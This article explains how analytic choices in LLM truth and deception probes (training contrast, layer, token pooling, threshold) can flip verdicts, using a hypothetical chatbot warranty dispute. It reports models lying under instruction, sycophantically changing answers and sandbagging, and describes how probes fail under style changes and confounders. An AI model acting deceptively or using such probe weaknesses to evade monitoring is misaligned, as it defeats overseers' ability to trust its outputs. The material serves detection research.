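# Analytic flexibility in truth probing: how layer, token position, probe type and other choices affect the verdict

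## How a truth probe reaches a verdict and where its user has choices

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and scores whether the model represents a statement as true or false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues show that a model can produce a false statement in one setting and contradict it in another. A model answered that the government had faked the Moon landing on a Hollywood set when told to play a conspiracy theorist, but that the landing was real when given its ordinary assistant instructions. The output alone does not show whether a falsehood is of this kind or an ordinary mistake. Since about 2023, researchers have trained probes hoping to tell the two apart, at first with simple facts about cities or translations and later with role-play and strategic deception.

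Whoever builds a probe must decide what examples to train it on, where in the model to read, which words to read, what kind of classifier to fit and where to put the cutoff between "true" and "false". Competent people make these choices differently, and the verdict on the same sentence can change as a result. This room for choice is called analytic flexibility. It is a nuisance in research, but it could be a serious problem when someone offers a probe's verdict as evidence about a particular output, such as in a court case.

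### From a sentence to a verdict

In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot has warranty terms in its instructions that exclude water damage, but it tells a customer, "The warranty covers water damage." The customer alleges that the model represented this disputed statement as false while producing it, and an expert trains a probe to find out.

The text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The disputed statement might be six tokens, one for each of its five words and one for the full stop, but the count can differ because each model family splits text in its own way. The customer's question and the shop's instructions are also split into tokens, and at this stage the expert must already decide how much of the original conversation to run through the model again.

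The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token, adds something to it and passes the sum to the next layer. These vectors, one per token at each layer, are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) closely examines Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Six tokens therefore produce 192 vectors, or nearly 800,000 numbers, none of which is labelled "true" or "false".

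A simple probe reads only some of these activations. Its user picks a layer and then a pooling rule, which determines which tokens the probe reads and how their activations or scores are combined into one. One common rule takes only the final token. Poulis and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The final token's vector can therefore draw on the whole statement, while an earlier token's vector can't reflect anything that follows it. Another common rule averages over all the tokens of the reply.

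Deception probes, which researchers train on honest versus deceptive responses or instructions rather than true versus false statements, use another variant. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) average over the reply but leave out its last five tokens, so that the probe picks up the effect of an instruction to deceive rather than the truth or falsity of the fact at the end of the sentence. That is sensible for their purpose, but applying the same rule to the disputed statement alone would leave only the token "The".

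What remains is one vector, *h*. A linear probe turns it into a score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The dot means that each number in *h* is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up, and *b* is a constant added to every score. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with *h* = (0.5, −0.8), *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = 0.4, the score would be 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. The weights come from training on statements labeled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France", often by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting *w* and *b* to two classes. Geometrically, *w* is an arrow in the space of activations. Researchers call it the truth direction because true statements should lie further along it than false ones. Most of the published probes discussed below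 are linear.

The last step turns the score of 0.6 into a verdict by comparing it with a decision threshold. The probe classifies the disputed statement as one that the model represents as true if the threshold is 0, and as false if the threshold is 1. Before this comparison, many probes convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. This number can be read as a 65 percent probability that the statement is true only if someone has checked that about 65 percent of comparable statements with that score are true.

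One complete set of these choices (training data, layer, pooling rule, probe type and threshold) is a specification. Even a well-chosen specification only shows that a signal is readable, not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke activations down into component features and found that the features a truth probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12 percent with those the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to.

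### Ranking a dataset and judging one statement

Papers on probes mostly report a number called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Take four statements and count the true ones as positive. The two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and the two false ones 0.9 and −1.3. There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one:

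- 2.1 against 0.9: right order
- 2.1 against −1.3: right order
- 0.4 against 0.9: wrong order
- 0.4 against −1.3: right order

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that ranked statements at random would average 0.5, and one that ranked every false statement above every true one would get 0. The calculation uses no threshold. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but could change verdicts based on a fixed threshold.

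The disputed statement scores 0.6. Thresholds of 0 and 1.5 each classify three of the four known statements correctly, and the probe's AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. But the probe classifies the disputed statement as true at a threshold of 0 and as false at 1.5.

A better probe does not remove the difficulty. If the true statements scored 2.1 and 1.6 and the false ones 0.2 and −1.3, the AUROC would be 1, and any threshold between 0.2 and 1.6 would sort all four correctly. The disputed statement's score falls in that gap, so its verdict would still depend on where the expert set the threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on probes under changing contexts, also cautions that an AUROC of exactly 0 or 1 describes the order of the observed scores and gives no certainty about the wider population of statements.

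Results on real data show the difference between a probe's ranking and its verdicts. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether small models had answered trivia questions correctly. Their main probe, a small neural network applied to Google's Gemma-2-2b, ranked answers to held-out questions from the same source with an AUROC of 0.76. Its individual verdicts were right 69 percent of the time.

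A probe's AUROC also depends on the dataset used to test it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested several earlier designs, including one that reads the model's activations as it replies to "Did you lie?" after each answer. This probe scored 0.90 when truthful answers followed ordinary instructions and false answers followed instructions for a persona such as the conspiracy theorist. When the researchers placed the same truthful answers after the persona's instructions too, the AUROC fell to 0.33, worse than chance. Somebody who quotes the 0.90 in support of a verdict assumes that the disputed statement resembles the first dataset more than the second.

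To judge a single statement, a probe's user also needs to know how common false statements are in the source it came from, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of false statements and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. If half of the statements from that source are false, a flagged statement has an 89 percent chance of being false. If only one in twenty is false, the chance drops to 30 percent, even though the probe, its threshold and its AUROC are the same. The right proportion is hard to estimate for a chatbot's replies to customers, and an expert who picks one has made another choice.

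Most published evidence on probes shows how well a probe separates true from false statements across a dataset. To conclude from this evidence that the model represented a particular disputed statement as false, a user also needs a threshold, a population of statements to compare it with, and some reason to think that it belongs to that population.

### Flexibility without dishonesty

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices an analyst makes during a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. To show how much these choices can affect a result, the paper reports an experiment with an impossible finding. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After the researchers adjusted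 for fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth, and the difference was statistically significant.

They also simulated experiments with no real effect. An analyst who follows one fixed plan should get a false "significant" result in 5 percent of them. When the analyst was free to make four ordinary choices (the outcome measure, the sample size, the control variables and which conditions to report), at least one analysis was significant in 61 percent of them.

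Simmons and colleagues attributed this to real ambiguity about the best choice combined with a wish for a particular result, not to bad faith. In about 30 articles with reaction-time data, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Because none of these cutoffs is wrong, an analyst can justify whichever one gives the result they want.

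Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can be misled even after running only one analysis. Let *y* be the data and φ the analyst's choices. In a preregistered study, φ is fixed in a time-stamped plan before anyone sees the result. In a fishing expedition, the analyst tries many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were worried about an intermediate case, in which the analyst runs a single analysis but φ depends on *y*, so different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. The analyst can honestly say they tried nothing else, but the procedure's error rate is still higher than that of a fixed plan, because it includes errors from the analyses they would have run on other data.

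Suppose an expert plots a probe's scores for the disputed statement token by token and sees them drop sharply at "covers". Averaging would blur the drop, so the expert reads the probe at that token, a reason any colleague would accept. If the drop had come at the full stop, reading the final token would have seemed just as natural. The expert uses one probe, gets one final score and doesn't intend to deceive, but the choice of pooling rule still depended on the data.

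Von Klinski and colleagues openly reported a similar decision in their published work. Their general rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two of the older probes, this led to layers 4 and 5, which looked too early. The researchers instead chose layers for those two by performance on a set of role-play lies, and arrived at layers 22 and 36. They described this as giving the older probes an advantage, and they also published the results for the early layers. The decision looks fair, but they would not have made it if the original rule had led to layers in the middle of the network.

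Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, extended the argument to machine learning in general. The forks there are the choices of dataset, performance measure and hyperparameters (settings fixed by hand or by search rather than learned directly from the data).

The analogy has limits. The 61 percent figure comes from significance tests with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, and a probe's verdict has no such rate to exceed. Probe builders also usually tune their settings on separate validation data rather than on the statement in question, which removes some of the flexibility. And Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity does little harm where real differences are large, samples big and measurements precise. Some probe datasets come close to meeting these conditions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues,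 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.95 for probes tested on the same kind of statement they were trained on, and at that level many reasonable specifications should agree about the dataset as a whole. But a disputed statement is a single case that may lie close to the decision boundary, and how often the choices change the verdict on such statements is an empirical question.

### What published studies chose

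The field does not seem to have a standard specification that experts would have to justify departing from. Several groups have worked on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, and they have not all used the same layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used deception probe in 2025. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt it using a selection procedure that they call consistent with the original, and read it at layer 22. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of the same model, but they optimized for a different goal, average performance across several types of truth. They also tried only every fifth layer to save computation. A search in steps of five that includes layer 33 skips layer 22, so they could hardly have chosen layer 22.

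Studies can also agree on a layer by accident. Two studies of Google's Gemma-2-9B both used layer 20, but Natarajan and colleagues kept it after trying layers 20, 25 and 31, while Tiwari and colleagues chose it partly because a ready-made tool for decomposing activations existed for that layer. Other studies avoid choosing a single layer. *HalluTracer* (2026), a method for predicting truthfulness before a model writes its answer, averages probe scores over all layers, and the lie probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) combine activations from several layers.

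Ying and colleagues compare their own probe with three earlier designs, and no two of the four match on all three of training data, probe type and tokens. Researchers also describe the older designs differently. Ying and colleagues say that the probe of Marks and Tegmark (2023) uses the difference between the average true and the average false activation, and that the Goldowsky-Dill probe trains on all tokens. Von Klinski and colleagues describe the first design as logistic regression, crediting it jointly to Marks and Tegmark and to Bürger and colleagues, and say that the second leaves out the last five tokens. An expert who promised to follow "the published method" would therefore need to specify which description they were using.

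The table gives the main settings. "Rebuilt" marks von Klinski and colleagues' reconstruction of an older design. The "Did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney and colleagues (2026).

| Study or design | Model | Layer | Tokens read in training | Probe type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, rebuilt | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | Each response token except the last five | Logistic regression |
| Marks and Tegmark/Bürger, rebuilt | Llama-3.3-70B | 18 | Final token of the statement | Logistic regression |
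| "Did you lie?", rebuilt | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 | Yes/No reply to the follow-up question | Logistic regression |
| von Klinski and colleagues, own probe | Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | Marker that ends the model's turn | Logistic regression |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | Average over the response | Logistic regression |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 20 | Average over the response except the last five | Logistic regression |
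| Tiwari and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 20 | Final token of the prompt | Linear probe that allows for negation |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32, one probe each | Final token of the statement | Logistic regression |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B | 14, 14, 20 | Added word "True" or "False" after the answer | Small neural network |

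## The choice of training data and instructions

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples its builder gives it. In the warranty case, one expert might train a probe on true and false sentences about cities. Another might place each sentence in one set after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to deceive. Each expert gets a score for "The warranty covers water damage", and each could call the result a lie detector. But the first probe's score shows whether the statement resembles true or false claims, while the second's shows whether the chatbot's reply resembles replies given under instructions to deceive.

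### What the training contrast measures

Most of the probes discussed here are trained on one of three contrasts: true against false sentences, honest against dishonest instructions, or honest replies against lies told in a role-play. In the role-play version that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt, a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe is trained to predict whether the model told the truth or deceived.

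Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023), the source of the instruction contrast, already separated the truth of a sentence from the honesty of its speaker. It has one method for "concepts" such as truthfulness and another for "functions" such as honesty. For a concept, the researcher shows the model a text, asks how much of the concept it contains, and by default reads the model's activations at the last token before the answer. For a function, the researcher compares the model's responses under two prompts, only one of which calls for the function, and reads the activations at every token of the response. The reasoning is that the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token.

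Labels based on the facts and labels based on the model's own answers can differ when a model follows an instruction to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were asked to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10 percent under the deceptive one. Probes trained to predict the model's own answer worked under all three instructions. A probe trained on those labels tracks what the model is about to say. Using the facts as labels instead would have reversed most of the labels in the deceptive condition. Which labels are right depends on what the researcher wants to find out, so it can't be determined from the activations.

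An instruction to deceive also doesn't guarantee deception. In the same experiment, Mistral-7B still labeled 92 percent of the simple affirmative statements correctly when told to be deceptive. Anyone who sorted its answers by instruction would get a "deceptive" group of mostly correct answers.

### How the instruction-pair method works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the honest/dishonest contrast into a deception probe, and Natarajan and colleagues built on it. In their version, a researcher does the following:

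1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Write two instructions that differ as little as possible. The default pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive person, making statements about the world.
3. Put the statement after each instruction as if the model had written it in reply. The model writes nothing itself, so the reply has the same words both times.
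4. Run both conversations through the model and record the activations for the reply at one layer.
5. Discard the reply's last five tokens and average the rest.
6. Repeat this for about 200 facts, and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before each reply.

The researcher can then score replies from conversations that contain neither instruction. A high score means the activations resemble those that followed the instruction to deceive.

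The fifth step is meant to keep the probe from picking up whether the finished sentence is true. After "The blue whale is the", the sentence can still end truthfully or falsely, so a difference between the two runs should reflect what the instruction has prepared the model to do. After "largest", the activations can also reflect that the claim is true, and perhaps that it clashes with the instruction to deceive.

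Five tokens is a rule of thumb and will not suit every sentence. "Spain borders Japan along most of its western side" is already false after three words. If each word is one token, the rule removes "of its western side" and the full stop but leaves the false claim.

A probe of this kind may be a poor fit for the customer's allegation that the model represented the warranty statement as false. Someone can follow an instruction to deceive by saying true things, and a novelist writes false sentences without deceiving anyone. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe trained with the default pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

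### How much the instructions matter

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out which choices matter most. They used different combinations of instruction pair, facts used as replies, layer (20, 25 or 31) and rule for selecting tokens, such as the first five or all but the last ten. They then applied analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing the spread in results among the factors that might explain it. They repeated the process on Llama-3.3-70B.

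| Choice | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma-2-9B | Share of variance in AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Not explained by any one choice | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The choice of instruction pair has the largest effect in both models, which differ in size and developer. This is the most direct evidence available on how the choices compare, but it is easy to overinterpret.

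The percentages are shares of a total, so the size of each effect depends on how much the AUROCs of the 2,000 probes varied. If their standard deviation were 0.10, for example, the instruction pairs alone would account for a standard deviation of about 0.084 and the layers for about 0.016. The percentages also describe variation in how well the probes ranked 150 replies from three datasets, not how often the verdict on a single reply changed.

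The shares also depend on which options the researchers tried. They tried only three layers, which may be one reason the layer's share is small. The paper lists 57 instruction pairs, many of which target different kinds of deception. Seven are controls for behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting privacy. If the sweep included these controls, they would probably produce some bad deception probes and so increase the instruction pair's share.

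The low figure for training facts, 2.5 percent, is probably the easiest to misuse. In the training data for an instruction-pair probe, each fact appears under both instructions and the label depends only on the instruction, so it makes sense that replacing facts about whales with conditional statements changes little. A truth probe is trained on the contrast between true and false statements, so the 2.5 percent figure is not evidence that the choice of statements is harmless there.

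Changing the instruction pair can affect a probe's AUROC greatly on one dataset and hardly at all on another. One of the ten test sets comes from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and covers facts that the model knows. With the default pair, the probe's AUROC on this set was 0.374, worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues kept the layer, facts and token rule the same but switched to a pair aimed at dishonesty under pressure, whose honest half was "State the truth even when it's inconvenient or unfavorable." The AUROC rose to 0.697. On another set, in which the model tries to convince a user of something, the best alternative pair raised the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985.

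Averaged over all ten datasets, the default pair scored 0.689. The researchers also picked the single pair that did best on the 150 separate replies, and it averaged 0.721. When they instead picked the pair that scored highest on each dataset, the average was 0.797. They present this last figure as an upper bound, since using the test labels to choose a pair inflates its score.

Two of their checks suggest that the gain isn't all luck. First, they split each dataset in half and compared 16 deception-specific probes on both halves. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45 percent of the time, against about 6 percent by chance. Second, they generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the default on 12 of the 16 sets, but it was among the top three probes on only 8. So an expert who knows what kind of deception to look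 for can probably do better than the default, though the probe that sounds most suitable will often not be the best.

Many of the 16 pairs produced similar probes. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, while the probe for counterfeit evidence formed its own group. Two experts who disagree about whether a statement is an exaggeration or an evasion may therefore get similar scores, but experts whose pairs fall in different groups may get different ones.

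Natarajan and colleagues also describe a case where the choice of pair reversed the verdict on a single reply. A model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or downplaying information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to address them promptly. The model answered truthfully. The probe trained with the default pair flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe trained with a pair about overt lies classified it as honest. The researchers suggest the default probe may respond to the model failing to do what its role calls for, while the other may respond more to whether the facts are correct. The shop's chatbot also speaks for a company under instructions, so the same disagreement could easily arise in the warranty case.

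### When truth travels with something else

Training data can also mislead a probe when the true examples share some other property. Models usually learn to be truthful as part of learning to follow instructions, so true answers also tend to follow instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by asking a model for a sum such as 7 + 6 and requiring the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the required format, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should still rank the correct answer higher.

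The table shows how well five probes did on this test with Llama-3.3-70B and on the persona tests described earlier. In the persona tests, true and false answers follow either different instructions or the same persona's instructions.

| Training contrast | Different instructions | Same persona instructions | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
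| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statements, plus answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four designs have similar results in the first column. All four score below chance on the format test, and the instruction-pair probe also does so when the persona's instructions precede both kinds of answer. Each design kept its own layer and rule for tokens, so the differences between them don't come only from training data.

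The first and last rows allow a cleaner comparison because both probes use the same layer, token and type of classifier. For the last row, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions such as always to answer "No". If the question was whether oxygen has the symbol O, they included both "Yes" and "No" in the training data and labeled "Yes" as true even though it disobeyed the instruction. This raised the score on the format test from 0.105 to 1.000. The added questions covered a new topic, chemical symbols, but a version restricted to the original topics did just as well, so the disobedient answers seem to have made the difference.

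The added examples target this problem, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The improvement on the persona tests is better evidence because those tests used quite different material. On Gemma-4-31B the improvement was larger, from 0.215 to 0.988 when both kinds of answer followed the persona's instructions.

More data doesn't necessarily remove such a confounder. The probe in the fourth row trained on about 130,000 replies, the most of any that von Klinski and colleagues tested, yet it had the lowest score on the format test. Passing known tests doesn't rule out other confounders either. On Gemma-4-31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the format test and on two similar tests, one for how probable an answer is and one for what a persona believes. But it scored only 0.171 when both kinds of answer followed the persona's instructions. Some other property must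 have affected its scores, but nobody has identified it.

### Transfer to other kinds of falsehood

An expert will rarely have training examples that closely match the disputed statement, so it matters how well a probe works on material unlike its training data. Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. From this result alone, one could reasonably conclude that the probe detects truth in general.

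They then tested probes on two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer, and looked for cases in which the model switched to that answer. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on both.

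The result on sycophancy is more worrying for practical use, because a chatbot could realistically tell customers what they want to hear. The result also seems to depend partly on how developers train their models. Probes trained on the non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the Llama-3.3-70B family, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version.

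The expectation-inverted result is harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues label a true statement as the lie in this dataset because the user expects a false one, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation consistently. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which is less surprising because its labels contradicted the facts.

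Deception probes can transfer even worse. In August 2026, a researcher independently ran the text of replies from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work through five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters). The replies covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 across the 30 tests that used a different dataset from the one used in training. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they mostly ranked the sandbagged answers as more honest than the honest ones.

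Reversing the sign of those scores would have produced respectable results, but an expert would need labeled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong. The test was also limited because a 70-billion-parameter model had written all the replies, so the smaller models were processing lies they had not generated. The format also changed from free-form dialogue in the role-play data to multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging data, which may explain some of the failure.

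A change of style alone can cause a similar failure. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, and on clean data the probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of at least 0.998. They performed much worse when the style changed. According to a summary of the paper's tables, the mean AUROC across eight styles, including pirate talk, sarcasm and Shakespearean English, was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

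Kumar fixed this by adding styled examples to the training data. The new probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on, and Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow. This is encouraging for an expert assessing a disputed statement that is merely phrased in an unusual way. It is weaker evidence that the probes would detect a new kind of lie, because the added examples changed the wording but kept the same honest/deceptive contrast.

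Other detectors also do worse on types of lie that were not in their training data. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned whole models to classify whether they had lied, using lies from 12 settings. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general truth direction

Ying and colleagues argue that training on one dataset may fail to find a general truth direction even when one exists, so these failures don't show that models have no general representation of truth.

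In an invented example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one, in every dataset. The second depends on the topic. In dataset A, true statements have activations (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3). In dataset B, true statements have (1, −2) and false ones (−1, 2).

In A, the second number separates the groups by a wider margin, so a probe trained only on A might end up with the weights *w* = (1, 3). These give true statements in A a score of 10 and false ones −10. In B, true statements score 1 − 6 = −5 and false ones 5, so the probe ranks every false statement above every true one and the AUROC is 0. But the weights (1, 0) would separate true from false perfectly in both datasets. Training on A and B together would push the probe toward weights like (1, 0), because relying on the second number no longer helps.

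Something similar may happen in real models. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper, reports that the directions a probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training set, while other directions carried the same contrast in a more abstract form that transferred. A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain, including on both kinds of lying where transfer had failed.

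They also found that the geometry of two probes predicts how well one will work on the other's data. For probes with weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, they calculated

similarity = (*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀ Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>) / (√(*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀ Σ *w*<sub>A</sub>) · √(*w*<sub>B</sub>ᵀ Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Without Σ this would be the ordinary cosine of the angle between the probes. Including it reduces the influence of directions in which the activations hardly vary. The adjusted measure explained 98 percent of the variance in transfer AUROC, against 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Unfortunately, an expert can't use it to vouch for a probe on a new kind of statement, because finding *w*<sub>B</sub> requires labeled examples of that kind.

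The joint probe was tested on new examples from domains it had trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a domain left out of training. Ying and colleagues also consider that a general direction may be a mixture of several domain-specific ones. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, adding most of the domain-specific directions to the model's activations made it slightly favor correct answers, while adding the general one had the opposite effect. Ying and colleagues recommend training on diverse data but warn that this can never guarantee coverage. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach furthest in *Telling FIBS*, using 163,016 training transcripts from 28 families of examples. They found that detection on unfamiliar tasks improved as they trained on more families.

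### Choosing data for the disputed statement

The chatbot in the warranty case contradicted a fact in its instructions. The customer's expert could therefore make a good case for training the probe on replies that repeat or contradict information given to the model, like those in the fourth row of the table above. The shop's expert could argue from that probe's score of 0.032 on the format test that it may be tracking obedience. They might prefer the design in the last row, which did best on the tests. But that design's training facts concern cities, translations and chemical symbols, which a model knows from its own training rather than from a shop's instructions. Both positions are reasonable, and the two probes could disagree.

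The experts could test both probes on warranty questions put to the same chatbot, using replies known to be true or false, but they would again have to choose the data and instructions. If they instruct the chatbot to lie, they are testing for instructed lies, whereas if they write the false replies themselves, they are testing how the model processes falsehoods it might never have produced. A new probe trained on these examples would probably get a high AUROC, since Natarajan and colleagues got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets when they trained and tested on the same one. But the persona tests show that a probe can score well on a dataset by detecting the instructions that produced the lies, so the experts would also need true and false replies that follow identical instructions.

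## The choice of layer

Two experts who agree on every training example can still choose different layers at which to probe "The warranty covers water damage". Each layer adds something to the vectors it receives, so a property that is easy to read at one layer may be missing at another, or mixed with other properties. Truth probes can score almost perfectly on familiar sentences over a wide range of layers, which makes the choice of layer look safer than it is.

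### What changes with depth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used causal patching to look for the activations that influence a model's judgment of a statement. They wrote a prompt with two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They ran the Toronto version through Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and saved its activations. Then they ran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run and measuring how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

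Three groups of activations had a large effect. One probably represents the city. Another covers the end of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that it represents whether the statement is true. The third directly encodes the answer the model is about to give. A probe that read the third group could score very well just by predicting that answer, which wouldn't show whether the model represented its own answer as false.

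Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations of true and false statements at successive layers. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones, so true plain statements fell on the same side as false negated ones. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and lined up in still later ones.

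### Negated sentences

Poulis and colleagues trained one probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. This result alone gives little reason to prefer one of those layers over another.

They then applied the same probes to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false negated sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, however, probes trained on the same plain sentences ranked the negated ones well.

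Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions taken from Bürger and colleagues. The general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction puts true plain statements on the same side as false negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the share explained by the polarity-dependent direction was falling.

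A probe trained without negated sentences can't distinguish the two directions, because "Paris is in France" falls on the true side of both and "Paris is in Australia" on the false side. The probe will tend to rely on whichever direction is stronger. In the invented example below, G is a statement's position along the general direction and P is its position along the polarity-dependent one. The probe gives P four times the weight of G at layer 7 and the reverse at a middle layer.

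| Statement | G | P | Score at layer 7 (G + 4P) | Score at a middle layer (4G + P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe at layer 7 classifies "Paris is not in Australia" as false and the probe at the middle layer classifies it as true. The two probes give identical scores to the plain sentences, so a test on plain sentences wouldn't show this difference. If the weights were equal, as they might be around layer 12, both negated sentences would score 0 and the probe couldn't separate them.

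The name "polarity-dependent" describes the pattern but doesn't identify the property that produces it. Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, which they call close association. "Paris" and "France" are associated with or without a "not" between them, so a probe that tracked association would score "Paris is not in France" as true. They also found that in LLaMA-2-70B, a sentence's truth correlated with its log probability at 0.85 for plain city sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that had learned to recognize likely text would therefore also tend to reverse on negated sentences.

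Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model has not yet computed a truth direction in the early layers, which may be slightly too strong. The general direction already explained about a tenth of the truth-related variance at layer 7, so a probe trained on both plain and negated sentences might find it there. Von Klinski and colleagues train their probe on both kinds, which should protect it from this reversal. The failure comes from combining an early layer with training on only one kind of sentence, and an expert could avoid it by changing either.

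Negation could realistically cause a problem in the warranty case. The chatbot could have made the same false claim by telling the customer, "Water damage is not excluded." An expert who trained a probe on sentences without negation and read an early layer might get opposite verdicts on the two wordings.
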